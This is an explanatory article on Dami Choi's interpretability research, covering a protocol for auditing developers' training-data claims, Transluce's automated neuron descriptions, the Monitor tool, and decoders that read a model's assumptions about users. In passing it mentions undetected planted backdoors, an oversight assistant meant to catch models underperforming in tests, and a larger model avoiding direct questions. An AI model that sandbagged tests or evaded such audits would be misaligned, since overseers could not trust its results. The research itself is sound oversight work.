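# Dami Choi's work on automated neuron descriptions and interpretability tools

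## Dami Choi's research and the problem of reading a model's neurons

Dami Choi is a machine-learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and output. Choi trained at the University of Toronto and joined Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, in August 2024. There, Choi led a project that produced a short English description of every neuron in one of Meta's Llama language models, and later one on reading a model's assumptions about its user from the model's internal values.

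Choi's earlier research was mostly on the theory and practice of training neural networks. *Dami Choi CV* lists an engineering degree from Toronto (2013 to 2018), a year as a resident at Google Brain, and from 2019 a doctorate at Toronto under Chris Maddison and David Duvenaud, during which Choi was also affiliated with the city's Vector Institute for AI research. Choi's papers from those years cover topics such as how to compare training algorithms fairly and how to keep training fast when loading the data is the bottleneck. From January to June 2024 Choi held an Astra Fellowship at Constellation, an AI-safety research centre in Berkeley. "Connecting the Dots", a co-written paper on language models that infer facts no single training document states, came out that June.

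As of May 2025, Choi's CV listed a job as Member of Technical Staff at Transluce and a doctorate still in progress, with no thesis. The latest entry in dblp's bibliography *Dami Choi*, last updated in January 2026, is a December 2025 paper written with four Transluce colleagues. Choi's public views are known through co-written papers, and even the three invited talks on the CV are titled after joint work.

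### Checking a developer's account of its training data

In an earlier paper directly relevant to AI oversight, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) asked how an outsider could check a company's account of the data used to train a model. Knowing the data helps an auditor choose what to test, since a model trained on texts about writing cyber-exploits needs different tests from one that never saw any. But a developer can lie about its data. An auditor could verify the account by repeating the whole training run, but this would be too expensive to do often.

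Their protocol has the developer hand over a transcript containing the training data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training). The auditor then uses an effect that the authors believed to be undocumented. A model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define memorization as the model's average loss (its prediction error) on held-out text minus its loss on *d*. In an honest transcript, this number jumps, on average, at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained *d*, while invented checkpoints lack the jump. A dishonest developer might also try to construct a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same weights. To block this, the protocol derives both the random starting weights and the order of the data from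 a cryptographic hash of the dataset, so changing one bit of one document changes both.

The pattern held on a small GPT-2 model that the researchers trained and on published checkpoints of the Pythia models, and it was clearer in larger models. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests used about 1.3% of the original training compute. The method still has large gaps. The memorization test cannot find data that the developer secretly adds, because the auditor has no copy of it to test. Retraining the suspicious segments can expose such additions, but a modest amount added to a few segments goes undetected, so the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. Choi and colleagues offered it as a first proposal for others to attack.

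### Transluce

The founders of Transluce, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, started from a similar distrust of self-reporting. In their open letter of October 2024 they wrote that "Companies building AI systems cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety", because commercial priorities give them a conflict of interest. They concluded that tools for inspecting AI have to be open, so that outsiders can test them as well as use them. The tools also have to be scalable, so the founders wanted to train AI systems to do the manual work that existing methods required of researchers. They planned to try the tools in public on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and then take them to the big labs and to governments.

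Readers on the forum LessWrong raised two difficulties. The first was that developers will optimise for any metric they can run themselves until it stops measuring what it should, whereas an evaluator who keeps the test private at least knows how many attempts a lab has made. The second was how this approach would work on closed models such as GPT-4o. Tools that read neurons need the model's weights, so unless the company gives them access, outsiders can study little more than a closed model's behaviour.

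By 2026 the lab was pressing for that kind of access. It founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. The forum's September 2026 open letter, featured on Transluce's *Governance* page, had more than 200 signatories and called on frontier companies to embed independent evaluators. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week arrangement for its staff to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations on site. Reading neurons is now one part of a wider programme, which Transluce's *Research* page groups into investigations of incidents with AI agents, evaluations of model behaviour, and the training of models for oversight. The neuron descriptions are in the oversight group. The most ambitious plan in that group, *Foundation Models for Oversight* (July 2026), proposes to train an assistant on the results of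 some 100,000 kinds of experiment on a model, each run on about 10,000 inputs, until the assistant can answer questions such as when the model underperforms in tests.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, gives funders no editorial control and bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. The lab had carried out no paid evaluations, and it took no money from AI developers themselves in 2025. But 32% of its revenue that year came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The lab's case for outside judgement therefore applies to itself too, because it depends on people with a stake in the industry, though less than a company depends on its own sales.

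### Neurons, activations and mixed meanings

In their letter, the founders described a model's neuron activations as megabytes of arbitrary numbers. A language model produces these numbers as it processes text. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately.

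The neurons sit in the MLP. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number in the incoming vector **h** by a weight of its own, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*a* = *f*(**w** · **h** + *b*)

The result *a* is the neuron's activation on that token, so a neuron has a hundred activations over a hundred-token passage. The layer then combines the activations of all its neurons into an output vector, which it adds back to **h**. Llama models use a variant called SwiGLU, which multiplies two such sums together, so an activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive.

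Training sets a language model's weights automatically, starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to improve predictions of the next token. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained model, usually with a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Nothing in the process favors neurons that are easy to understand, so a single neuron can activate strongly on both legal citations and the names of vegetables, for example. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is that there are far more useful concepts than neurons, so the model spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. This does little harm to the model's performance as long as the concepts seldom appear together, but it makes the neuron much harder for a person to label, because a label that covers the citations leaves out the vegetables.

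*Sparse autoencoders*, or SAEs, are meant to undo the mixing. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rewrite a vector of activations **x** as a much longer list **z**, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild **x** from that list. Training penalises it both for errors in the rebuilt vector and for using too many entries at once. Researchers hope that each entry of **z**, known as a feature, will then stand for one concept. *Language over Content* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in multilingual models, recounts in its survey of earlier work that researchers first treated raw neurons as the readable units, ran into polysemanticity, and turned to SAEs. Many have since moved to transcoders, which also use a sparse list of features but take the input of an MLP and predict its output, and so imitate the computation itself. A researcher can then change one feature, feed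 the difference back into the running model, and see whether its behaviour changes. The transcoders in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

As that number shows, SAEs and transcoders still leave somebody to work out what each feature means, and there are usually more features than there were neurons. The learned dictionary also only approximates the model, whereas the neurons are actual parts of it. So there was always a case for using neurons, and it has recently become stronger. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Choi's team had chosen to work with neurons two years earlier, when polysemanticity was the standard objection to doing so.

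### Describing neurons by machine

The traditional way to find out what a neuron does is to collect its exemplars, the text excerpts that activate it most strongly, and have a person look for what they share. This works for a handful of neurons, but a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, has 307,200. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need more than twelve years of full-time work to examine them all.

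In 2023 a team at OpenAI that included Steven Bills, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Leike handed the job to GPT-4. Their method has three steps. GPT-4 first acts as the explainer: it reads excerpts marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short description. It then acts as the simulator. Given only the description and some text, it predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token. The last step compares the predicted activations *s* with the real ones *a*, and the simulation score is in essence their correlation:

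score = cov(*s*, *a*) / (σ*ₛ* σ*ₐ*)

The covariance, cov, measures how much the predicted and real activations rise and fall together, and the σ's are their standard deviations. A score of 1 means the predictions follow the real activations perfectly, apart from a possible difference in scale, and a score of 0 means the predictions are useless. If the description is "full stops", the simulator will predict high values on full stops and low values everywhere else, so the score drops if the neuron also activates on closing brackets.

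This is appealing because it replaces a subjective judgment about whether a description sounds right with a score that a machine can compute for every neuron. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those that people wrote. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a description that scored 0.8 or more, and most of these neurons were not very interesting. The technique also did less well on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. But scores rose with more capable explainers, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description using the neuron's activations on them.

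A low score is hard to interpret because it has at least three possible causes. The description may be bad, the simulator may have misapplied a good description, or the neuron may do something that no short phrase can capture. High scores also have limits, which OpenAI acknowledged. The description covers only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron then does. A neuron that activates on full stops might help capitalize the next word or count sentences, and it would get the same description and score either way. Because the score is a correlation on a particular sample of text, a high-scoring description may also fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

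The procedure also needed a great deal of computation, even for GPT-2. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) still judged descriptions by simulation, but tried to produce better ones with less computation. They used a fine-tuned explainer with only 8 billion parameters and described the neurons of a much more modern model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

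## How Transluce's neuron descriptions are made and scored

Choi's team kept the explainer-and-simulator scheme that OpenAI had used to describe every neuron in GPT-2, but changed most of its parts. The model whose neurons they described has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. The team generated two descriptions for every neuron, one for its strongly positive activations and one for its strongly negative ones.

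### Two polarities per neuron

If **h** is the vector that enters the MLP for a given token, the activation of a neuron with weights **w**₁ and **w**₂ is

*a* = SiLU(**w**₁ · **h**) × (**w**₂ · **h**)

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first sum therefore works as a gate, and when the gate is open, the second sum decides the sign of the activation. If the first sum is 4, a second sum of 3 gives an activation of about 11.8, and a second sum of −3 gives about −11.8. If the first sum is −4 and the second is 3, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is about −0.2.

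The positive and negative directions are the neuron's two polarities, and there is a good reason to describe them separately. While the gate is open, the activation is roughly the product of the two sums, *g* and *u*, and by ordinary algebra

*gu* = ¼[(*u* + *g*)² − (*u* − *g*)²]

So the activation is strongly positive when **h** lines up with **w**₁ + **w**₂, and strongly negative when **h** lines up with **w**₁ − **w**₂. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that these two directions are close to perpendicular in practice, so the texts at one end of a neuron's range may be unrelated to those at the other. Sometimes they are related, though. Choi and colleagues show a neuron whose most negative excerpts are about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, while its most positive ones include the phrase "east coast" and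 a time stamp from the US Eastern time zone.

### From exemplars to candidate descriptions

The team looked for exemplars in all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million real conversations with chatbots, and in 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text. They cut the text into pieces of up to 95 tokens and divided the pieces into three equal sets, one each for writing descriptions, choosing between them and running final tests. They collected separate exemplars for each polarity.

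The explainer, a small commercial model called GPT-4o-mini, reads 10 to 20 exemplars at a time. In the earlier GPT-2 work, the explainer's input listed each token next to its activation value. Choi's team found that models had trouble with text broken up this way, so they dropped the numbers and put double braces around the most active tokens, which raised scores. Their prompt also contains one solved example. The team uses best-of-*k* sampling, in which the explainer writes *k* descriptions of the same neuron and the team keeps the one that scores best. The exemplars and the solved example change between attempts so that the descriptions vary.

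Neuron 8883 in layer 31, or L31/N8883, shows why one attempt is often not enough. Its positive exemplars include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a software bug report, a Russian sentence about datasets and an Italian one about dark matter. The explainer produced these five candidates:

| Candidate description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |
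| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Stability, reliability or the quality of something | 0.08 |
| Delimited technical or context-specific terms | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The exemplars share the letters "ab" or their Cyrillic equivalent, as in ABLE, NOTABUG, *наборов* and *stabilito*, but no topic. Three of the candidates describe a topic and are nearly useless as predictions, including the one about stability, which a person skimming the excerpts might well have accepted. The five scores average 0.25, so a single attempt would probably have given a bad description.

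### The simulator and the score

To score a candidate, the team takes the 20 excerpts from the second set that activate the neuron most strongly, plus five random ones. The simulation score is again a correlation (Pearson's), calculated across the pooled tokens of all 25 excerpts. The team includes the random excerpts to penalise vague descriptions, which would lead the simulator to predict activity where there is none.

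The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the simulator because running a large general-purpose model on dozens of candidates for every neuron would have been too slow. The fine-tuned model outputs a level from 0 to 10 at each token in a single pass. Ideally the team would have trained it on accurate descriptions, but these are expensive to write by hand, so they trained in two stages. They trained the first simulator on randomly chosen candidates, good and bad, for about 2,100 neurons. They then used it to rank the candidates for a new sample of 2,000 neurons, and trained a second simulator on the highest-ranked ones. Neither stage used human judgement, so the first simulator's mistakes could have passed into the second.

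### Distillation, cost and returns to sampling

Best-of-*k* sampling takes a lot of compute, so the team reduced the amount needed through distillation, training a model on the best outputs of another model or of a more compute-intensive procedure. For each polarity of 2,000 neurons, they drew 50 candidates from GPT-4o-mini, kept the best, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions like it. They then drew 25 candidates from this improved explainer for each polarity of every neuron in the model and published the best. They also distilled the improved explainer into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored slightly higher. They published the GPT-4o-mini version's descriptions because they could run it faster than they could run the Llama version on their own GPUs.

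Writing the descriptions cost $15,951 and scoring them cost $5,174, or about $0.046 per neuron in total, not counting the search for exemplars or the training of the models. In many layers the most common scores were around 0.5 or higher, whereas in the GPT-2 study they were mostly close to 0. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, since the subject model, the text and the simulator were all different. Transluce's scores were lowest around layer 11 and rose again towards the end of the model.

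The average best-of-*k* score followed a power law in *k*, rising quickly at first and then ever more slowly towards a ceiling. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 candidates also predicted the results for 26 to 50, so the team could estimate how much extra computation would raise the score. They estimated that the original GPT-4o-mini would need 150 candidates to match the distilled version's score with 50.

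Two standard ways of improving a language model's answers lowered the scores: chain-of-thought prompting, in which the explainer reasons step by step before answering, and adding more solved examples. Choi and colleagues suspect that both make the candidates more alike, leaving less variety to choose from. This cannot fully explain the drop, because extra examples also lowered the score when the explainer wrote only one description.

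### The comparison with a human expert

Choi and colleagues say their descriptions are similar in quality to a human expert's. The expert was one of the authors. Four people wrote trial descriptions, and the one with consistently higher scores then described 100 random neurons, one polarity each, from the same exemplars the explainer used. On the test excerpts, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

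This simulator was trained on descriptions very similar to the automated ones, which could have biased the result in their favor. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model that they had not fine-tuned for the task. The automated descriptions still scored higher, 0.38 to 0.34, but the gap was smaller. They had the higher score for 65 neurons.

But the annotator wrote an average of three descriptions per neuron while the explainer wrote 25, and choosing from more attempts raises scores in this method. A comparison at three attempts each would have been more informative. The annotator did have one advantage, which was being able to run the simulator and revise a description after seeing its score. Both tests also measure how well a language model can use a description, not whether a person would find it clear or true. The evidence therefore supports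 only the claim that the pipeline does at least as well on this metric as one practised person spending about 3.6 minutes per neuron, which is narrower than a claim of human-level quality. That result is still useful, because writing more than 900,000 descriptions by hand is impractical.

### What the scores leave out

The scores mostly concern extreme activations. Twenty top excerpts from billions of tokens show only a tiny part of what a neuron does, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours they wanted to understand sometimes depended on weaker activations. They say the same pipeline could describe excerpts from lower in the range. There is some later evidence that strong activations matter most. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in a Qwen model exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, though even the top 3% is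 a far larger set than 20 excerpts. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's top activations are about as easy to tell apart from other text as those of a transcoder feature, but that neurons do noticeably worse when the excerpts come from their full range, so descriptions written from the top excerpts will tend to make neurons look more consistent than they are.

The simulator itself may have drifted away from human understanding. Choi and her colleagues also raise the possibility that fine-tuning could teach it to exploit patterns in the wording of descriptions that mean nothing to a person. They suggest training future simulators on predictions made by people. The best outside check so far comes from Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, who tested descriptions of 2,560 of the same model's neurons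 without a simulator. They had a language model read each description and write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced the higher average activation. Transluce's descriptions passed 89.8% of the time, against 85.6% for ordinary single-attempt descriptions from the same exemplars. Selection by simulator therefore produced better descriptions on an independent test, but the gain was modest and the test is lenient, since an uninformative description would pass about half the time.

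Gur-Arieh and colleagues focused on a weakness that Choi's descriptions share with the GPT-2 ones: they don't cover how a neuron affects the model's output. One of their examples is a feature that activates on text about business competition and makes the model more likely to write "war", as in "trade war" or "bidding war". An adequate description would need to include both facts. To test the output side, they held a neuron at a high activation while the model continued an open-ended prompt such as "I think". A judge model then tried to pick the resulting text out of three sets, using only the description. Transluce's descriptions did worse on this test than descriptions the researchers generated from the words a neuron promotes, which also take much less compute to produce. Choi and colleagues had said that their pipeline describes what a model represents and not how it reaches decisions.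 They stated the scope fairly, but it seriously limits how useful the descriptions are for steering, i.e. changing activations to change the model's behaviour.

A description can miss a neuron's effect on the model's output, as it does for one neuron in layer 28 of the same Llama model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study done at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that this neuron adds the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The description in Choi's database does not include the word "John". The neuron's inputs look like a jumble of hacking and scripture, even though its effect on the output is simple.

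Other neurons may really have several meanings, and the pipeline gives each polarity only one description. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use language-model agents to draft a broad explanation, split it into separate conditions, cluster those, and refine a description of each cluster. They count between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings per neuron in the four layers of Llama-3.1-8B that they examined. I would not treat that as typical, because they studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may well be the least specific. Their method also tends to split meanings finely. For one neuron, a description in the style of Choi's pipeline named certain US university towns. *NeuronScope* replaced it with three: the word "Rolla" (one of those towns), towns known for an institution, and towns in general. Those look like one idea at three levels of breadth. The paper compares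 its method with Choi's only through examples like this one, without scores, so it remains unclear how much accuracy is lost by using a single description.

### Models that describe their own features

Transluce has also tried to describe features without exemplars, in a joint project with MIT that included two of Choi's co-authors. In the resulting paper, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a feature's vector directly into a language model's input, where a word would go, and train the model to answer with the feature's description. The features came from SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, and the team built its simulator in the same way as Choi's.

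The researchers tested whether a model explains itself better than other models can explain it. A judge model compared each answer with the existing description, and scores are reported out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 on its own features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70 on the same features. Llama-3.1-70B, which is far more capable, scored 64, or 74 after the researchers trained a layer to translate between the two Llama models' activations. Llama-3.1-8B's lead over Qwen widened on whole activation vectors, which the explainers had not trained on, where it had a simulation score of 0.50 and Qwen had 0.21. With 0.8% of the training data, the explainer did about as well as a method that looks up the most similar feature in the full training set.

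The paper calls this privileged access. It may come more from similarity between the models than from anything like self-knowledge, since the older Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features just as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The method cannot simply replace the neuron pipeline, because it needs existing descriptions to learn from, and in early experiments the explainers struggled with features from outside the model's main stream of token vectors.

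### Neurons or SAE features

The team could have applied Choi's pipeline to SAE features, since nothing in it is specific to neurons. They chose neurons because the descriptions were already useful for understanding the model and because training SAEs takes extra computation. They found that some neurons had mixed meanings, such as "Bible" neurons that activated on text unrelated to the Bible, and suggested that these unrelated activations might help explain some of the model's errors.

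Evidence for the usual objection to neurons came from a study by Anthropic (2023), in which a rater gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14 for interpretability. That study used a single-layer model, however, and results for larger models have been different. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which Transluce first released in November 2025, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They found that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as those made of SAE features.

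Cammarata, who had started the GPT-2 project at OpenAI, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that about 90% of neuron polarities in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These are preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges how much the numbers depend on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as one thing. Shone and Dunlap looked at outputs, so their result is less sensitive to the choice of activation range. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

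Shabalin and Piotrowski's study is the most damaging to learned dictionaries because it examines their individual features. Across 13 transcoders, many features were near-copies of single neurons, and these accounted for more than half of all feature activations in late layers. The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared in the second run, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neuron polarities. It is hard to be confident that a feature was part of the model if it disappears when someone retrains the dictionary.

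The same study also contains the best current case for keeping learned features. Transcoder features are much better than neurons at capturing narrow concepts. For 1,500 specific two-word phrases, the feature the researchers selected activated most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the selected neuron almost never did. When a Gemma model translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons with mixed meanings, while transcoder features each combined a few neurons into a clean representation of "red". Learned features score higher than neurons on standard interpretability tests, and few of them are near-copies of neurons in early layers.

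I think neurons were much more promising than they seemed in 2024, at least for strong activations in the later layers, but that a learned dictionary is still worth trying for somebody looking for one narrow concept. Even with good descriptions, though, a model uses too many neurons for a person to read them all. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person who wants to know why a model produced a particular word needs some way to find the few descriptions that matter.

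## The Monitor interface and the decoders that followed it

Transluce released the neuron descriptions in October 2024 together with Monitor, an interface that helps people find the descriptions relevant to a particular answer. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced the interface in *Monitor*, and Choi was the fourth of six authors. Choi led the work on the database that Monitor searches, but nothing in the author list indicates that Choi also led the work on the interface or its experiments.

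### How Monitor narrows the search

The user chats with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Monitor lists neurons that were active in the conversation. It can rank them by activation or by attribution. A high activation, relative to the neuron's usual range, means that the neuron responded strongly to the text, but the neuron may still have had no effect on the answer. Attribution estimates that effect. For a neuron with activation *a*, and an output word to which the model gives the score *y*,

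attribution = *a* × ∂*y*/∂*a*

The derivative measures how fast the score changes with the activation, so the attribution is roughly how far *y* would drop if someone set the neuron to zero. A neuron with an activation of 6 and a derivative of 0.05 gets an attribution of 0.3, while one with an activation of 20 and a derivative of zero gets an attribution of zero, even if it is near the top of the other ranking. Ranking by attribution partly makes up for the lack of information about outputs in the descriptions.

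The ranked list can still be long, so Monitor has an "AI linter" (programmers use linters to flag likely mistakes in code) that groups neurons with similar descriptions. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. GPT-4o-mini shortens each description, an embedding model turns it into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups descriptions whose vectors point in similar directions. GPT-4o-mini then titles each cluster and rates how closely its members are related.

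The user can also steer the model by typing a phrase such as "Bible verses". Monitor finds the neurons whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the phrase, and the user can strengthen them or set their activations to zero before the model answers again. Steering tests the neurons' effect on the answer more directly than attribution, which assumes that the effect of a small change can be scaled up to a large one.

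### The decimal test

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often answers that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Monitor highlighted neurons with seemingly unrelated descriptions about Bible verses and dates. To see whether these neurons contributed to the error, Meng and colleagues tested the model on 1,280 similar comparisons. The unmodified model got 55% right, little better than guessing. With 500 Bible-verse neurons silenced, about 0.1% of the neurons in the model, it got 76% right. Silencing random neurons left accuracy at 54–57%, so the improvement did not come merely from disturbing the model. For an intervention on more than one group of neurons, the write-up gives an accuracy of 77% in one place and 79% in another.

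The reason this works is less clear. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September, so the model may be ordering the numbers as if they were verses or dates. Alternatively, the neurons may interfere with the arithmetic without supplying any ordering. The label could also be incomplete, since a neuron that activates most strongly on scripture references may also respond, more weakly, to any pair of numbers separated by punctuation. Meng and colleagues warned about overfitting. A search for neurons that repair one known error can easily find a set that does little to fix other errors.

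Dasdan and colleagues, for example, used the tool without this kind of intervention. They gave 54 moral prompts to Llama, including 31 variants of the trolley problem, and recorded the neurons and clusters that the tool listed. About 5% of the neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The highest-ranked of these typically came third in the list for trolley problems but ninth for other prompts. Clusters with titles about sport were among the ten largest for 8 of the 17 classic dilemmas and policy questions.

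Dasdan and colleagues warn against concluding that the model treats moral dilemmas partly as games. Monitor is much better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them, because the simulator tests neuron descriptions but nothing tests the cluster titles, which are summaries of summaries. Dasdan and colleagues also did not check the descriptions on their own prompts or run interventions, and some of their rankings change if a single neuron gets a different label.

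### From labels to questions

Monitor users still have to work out what a set of labels means. Another approach is to train a second language model, the decoder, to answer questions about the activations directly. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) developed the version that Choi's team later used.

Their training examples start with a hidden instruction, such as to answer like a pirate, followed by an ordinary question about the colour of the sky. They record the subject model's activations only on the question. The decoder starts as a copy of the subject model, and the researchers insert the recorded activations directly into its input, as Li's team later did with SAE features. They then ask the decoder how the assistant will speak and train it to answer "Like a pirate". The instruction is not in the decoder's input, but the subject model's attention has already carried information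 about it into the question's activations. If the decoder also received the instruction's activations, it could learn to copy the words instead of interpreting the model's state.

Researchers can also use the decoder to steer the subject model. They choose a question and the answer they want, calculate which small changes to the activations would make the decoder more likely to give that answer, and apply the changes repeatedly. Changing the decoder's answer may not change the subject model's behaviour, an issue that became important in Choi's next project.

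### What a model assumes about its user

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the assumptions chatbots make about their users, which the users may never learn about. An assistant that assumes a user is a novice programmer may give worse code, and one that assumes a user is paranoid may reinforce their fears.

A decoder should be trained to report what the model believes about the user, even when that belief is false. If a model wrongly assumes that a man is a woman, the decoder should report "woman". The team therefore defined a *revealed belief* by the model's behaviour. They asked the model follow-up questions whose answers depend on the attribute, such as where to renew a driving licence, and a judge model decided what each answer assumed about the user. An answer that recommends a centre in Tokyo reveals a belief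 that the user lives in Japan. The revealed belief is the average of these judgements over several answers.

They used this definition to build a training set called SynthSys, which covers 80 attributes, such as exercise habits and marital status, each with 3 to 20 possible values. Every example pairs a system prompt (background instructions to the assistant) that reveals the attribute with a user question whose answer depends on it. For example, the system prompt might mention that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat. The team kept an example only if the model's answers revealed the intended value, and did so more strongly than without the system prompt. The second condition matters because models have default assumptions, such as that users are American. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they kept about 79,000 of 399,000 examples. As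 in LatentQA, the decoder gets activations only from the user's question.

The most realistic reading test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and people who had filled in a demographic survey. The decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly. It matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time, which was also better than a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations) that the team had trained on the users' real genders. Researchers often train probes on true facts and treat the output as the model's belief, so this is good evidence that the distinction between the facts and the model's belief matters in practice.

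But the team could measure revealed beliefs on PRISM only for gender and only in the smaller model. Most questions they tried strongly biased the answer. When they asked Llama for a story about the user, for example, the main character was almost always female. They used requests for a Wikipedia-style infobox and an obituary instead, and kept only the conversations where both gave the same result. The 73% therefore leaves out cases where the model's assumption differed between the two requests.

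For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the decoder identified gender on PRISM with an accuracy of 0.47, compared with 0.26 when the model was asked an open question and 0.06 when it was asked a multiple-choice one. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. The low scores for direct questions suggest that the larger model avoids answering them. But 0.47 is no better than guessing between male and female, so the result is stronger evidence that asking fails than that the decoder works.

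Asking the model also did well on many of the other attributes, and a decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' more general data was nearly perfect on one of the synthetic tests. The case for a specialised decoder is therefore strongest for attributes that models are reluctant to discuss.

### Why good reading did not guarantee good steering

The team compared a decoder that reads only layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model with one that reads every layer, and neither was clearly better at reading. To test control, they changed the activations over 20 small steps until the decoder's answer changed, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon, then put the changed activations back into the subject model. The model's behaviour usually moved towards the new answer with the all-layer decoder, but changed much less with the one-layer decoder, even though that decoder's answer had changed.

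Part of the reason may be that later tokens draw on earlier ones at every layer. A change at layer 15 leaves the user's message intact in the layers below, where the model can still access the original information. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because another decoder that read the keys and values (the quantities that attention uses to pass information between tokens) from all layers steered as badly as the one-layer version. Gradient steps may find changes that alter a particular decoder's output without altering anything the subject model uses.

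A further experiment supports that interpretation. Using the circuit-tracing method of Arora's team, Choi and colleagues found small sets of 14, 26 and 8 neurons that influenced whether the subject model placed a user in France, India or South Korea. When they strengthened one of these sets, the model's answers shifted towards that country and so did both decoders' answers, although neither decoder had been trained on such changes. The one-layer decoder did as well as the all-layer one. It can evidently detect a real change in the model's assumption, but it is of little help in producing one.

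This is the most convincing test in the study because the team found the neurons without the decoder. But it covers only three countries, and a person picked the neurons from the circuits by hand.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

The user-belief decoder has two obvious limitations. Its training needs labelled examples, and nobody can see which parts of the activations led to an answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to address both by putting an encoder between the subject model and the decoder. For each token's activation vector **a**, the encoder computes

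**a**′ = *W*ₑₘᵦ TopK(*W*ₑₙ𝒸 **a** + **b**)

The matrix *W*ₑₙ𝒸 and the offsets **b** score each of 32,768 learned concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and *W*ₑₘᵦ turns the result into a vector that the decoder can read. The decoder receives this vector instead of the original activations. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it has to pick out concepts that are useful for many different questions.

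Most of the training uses ordinary web text. The researchers take a passage of 48 tokens and split it into three equal parts. The subject model reads the first two, and the encoder compresses the model's activations on the middle part into concepts. The decoder then predicts the last part one token at a time, using those concepts and the earlier tokens of the last part. This requires no labels because the text provides the correct answers. Afterwards the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions from SynthSys. They label the concepts with Choi's neuron-description pipeline, so a person can look up which ones were active when the decoder gave an answer.

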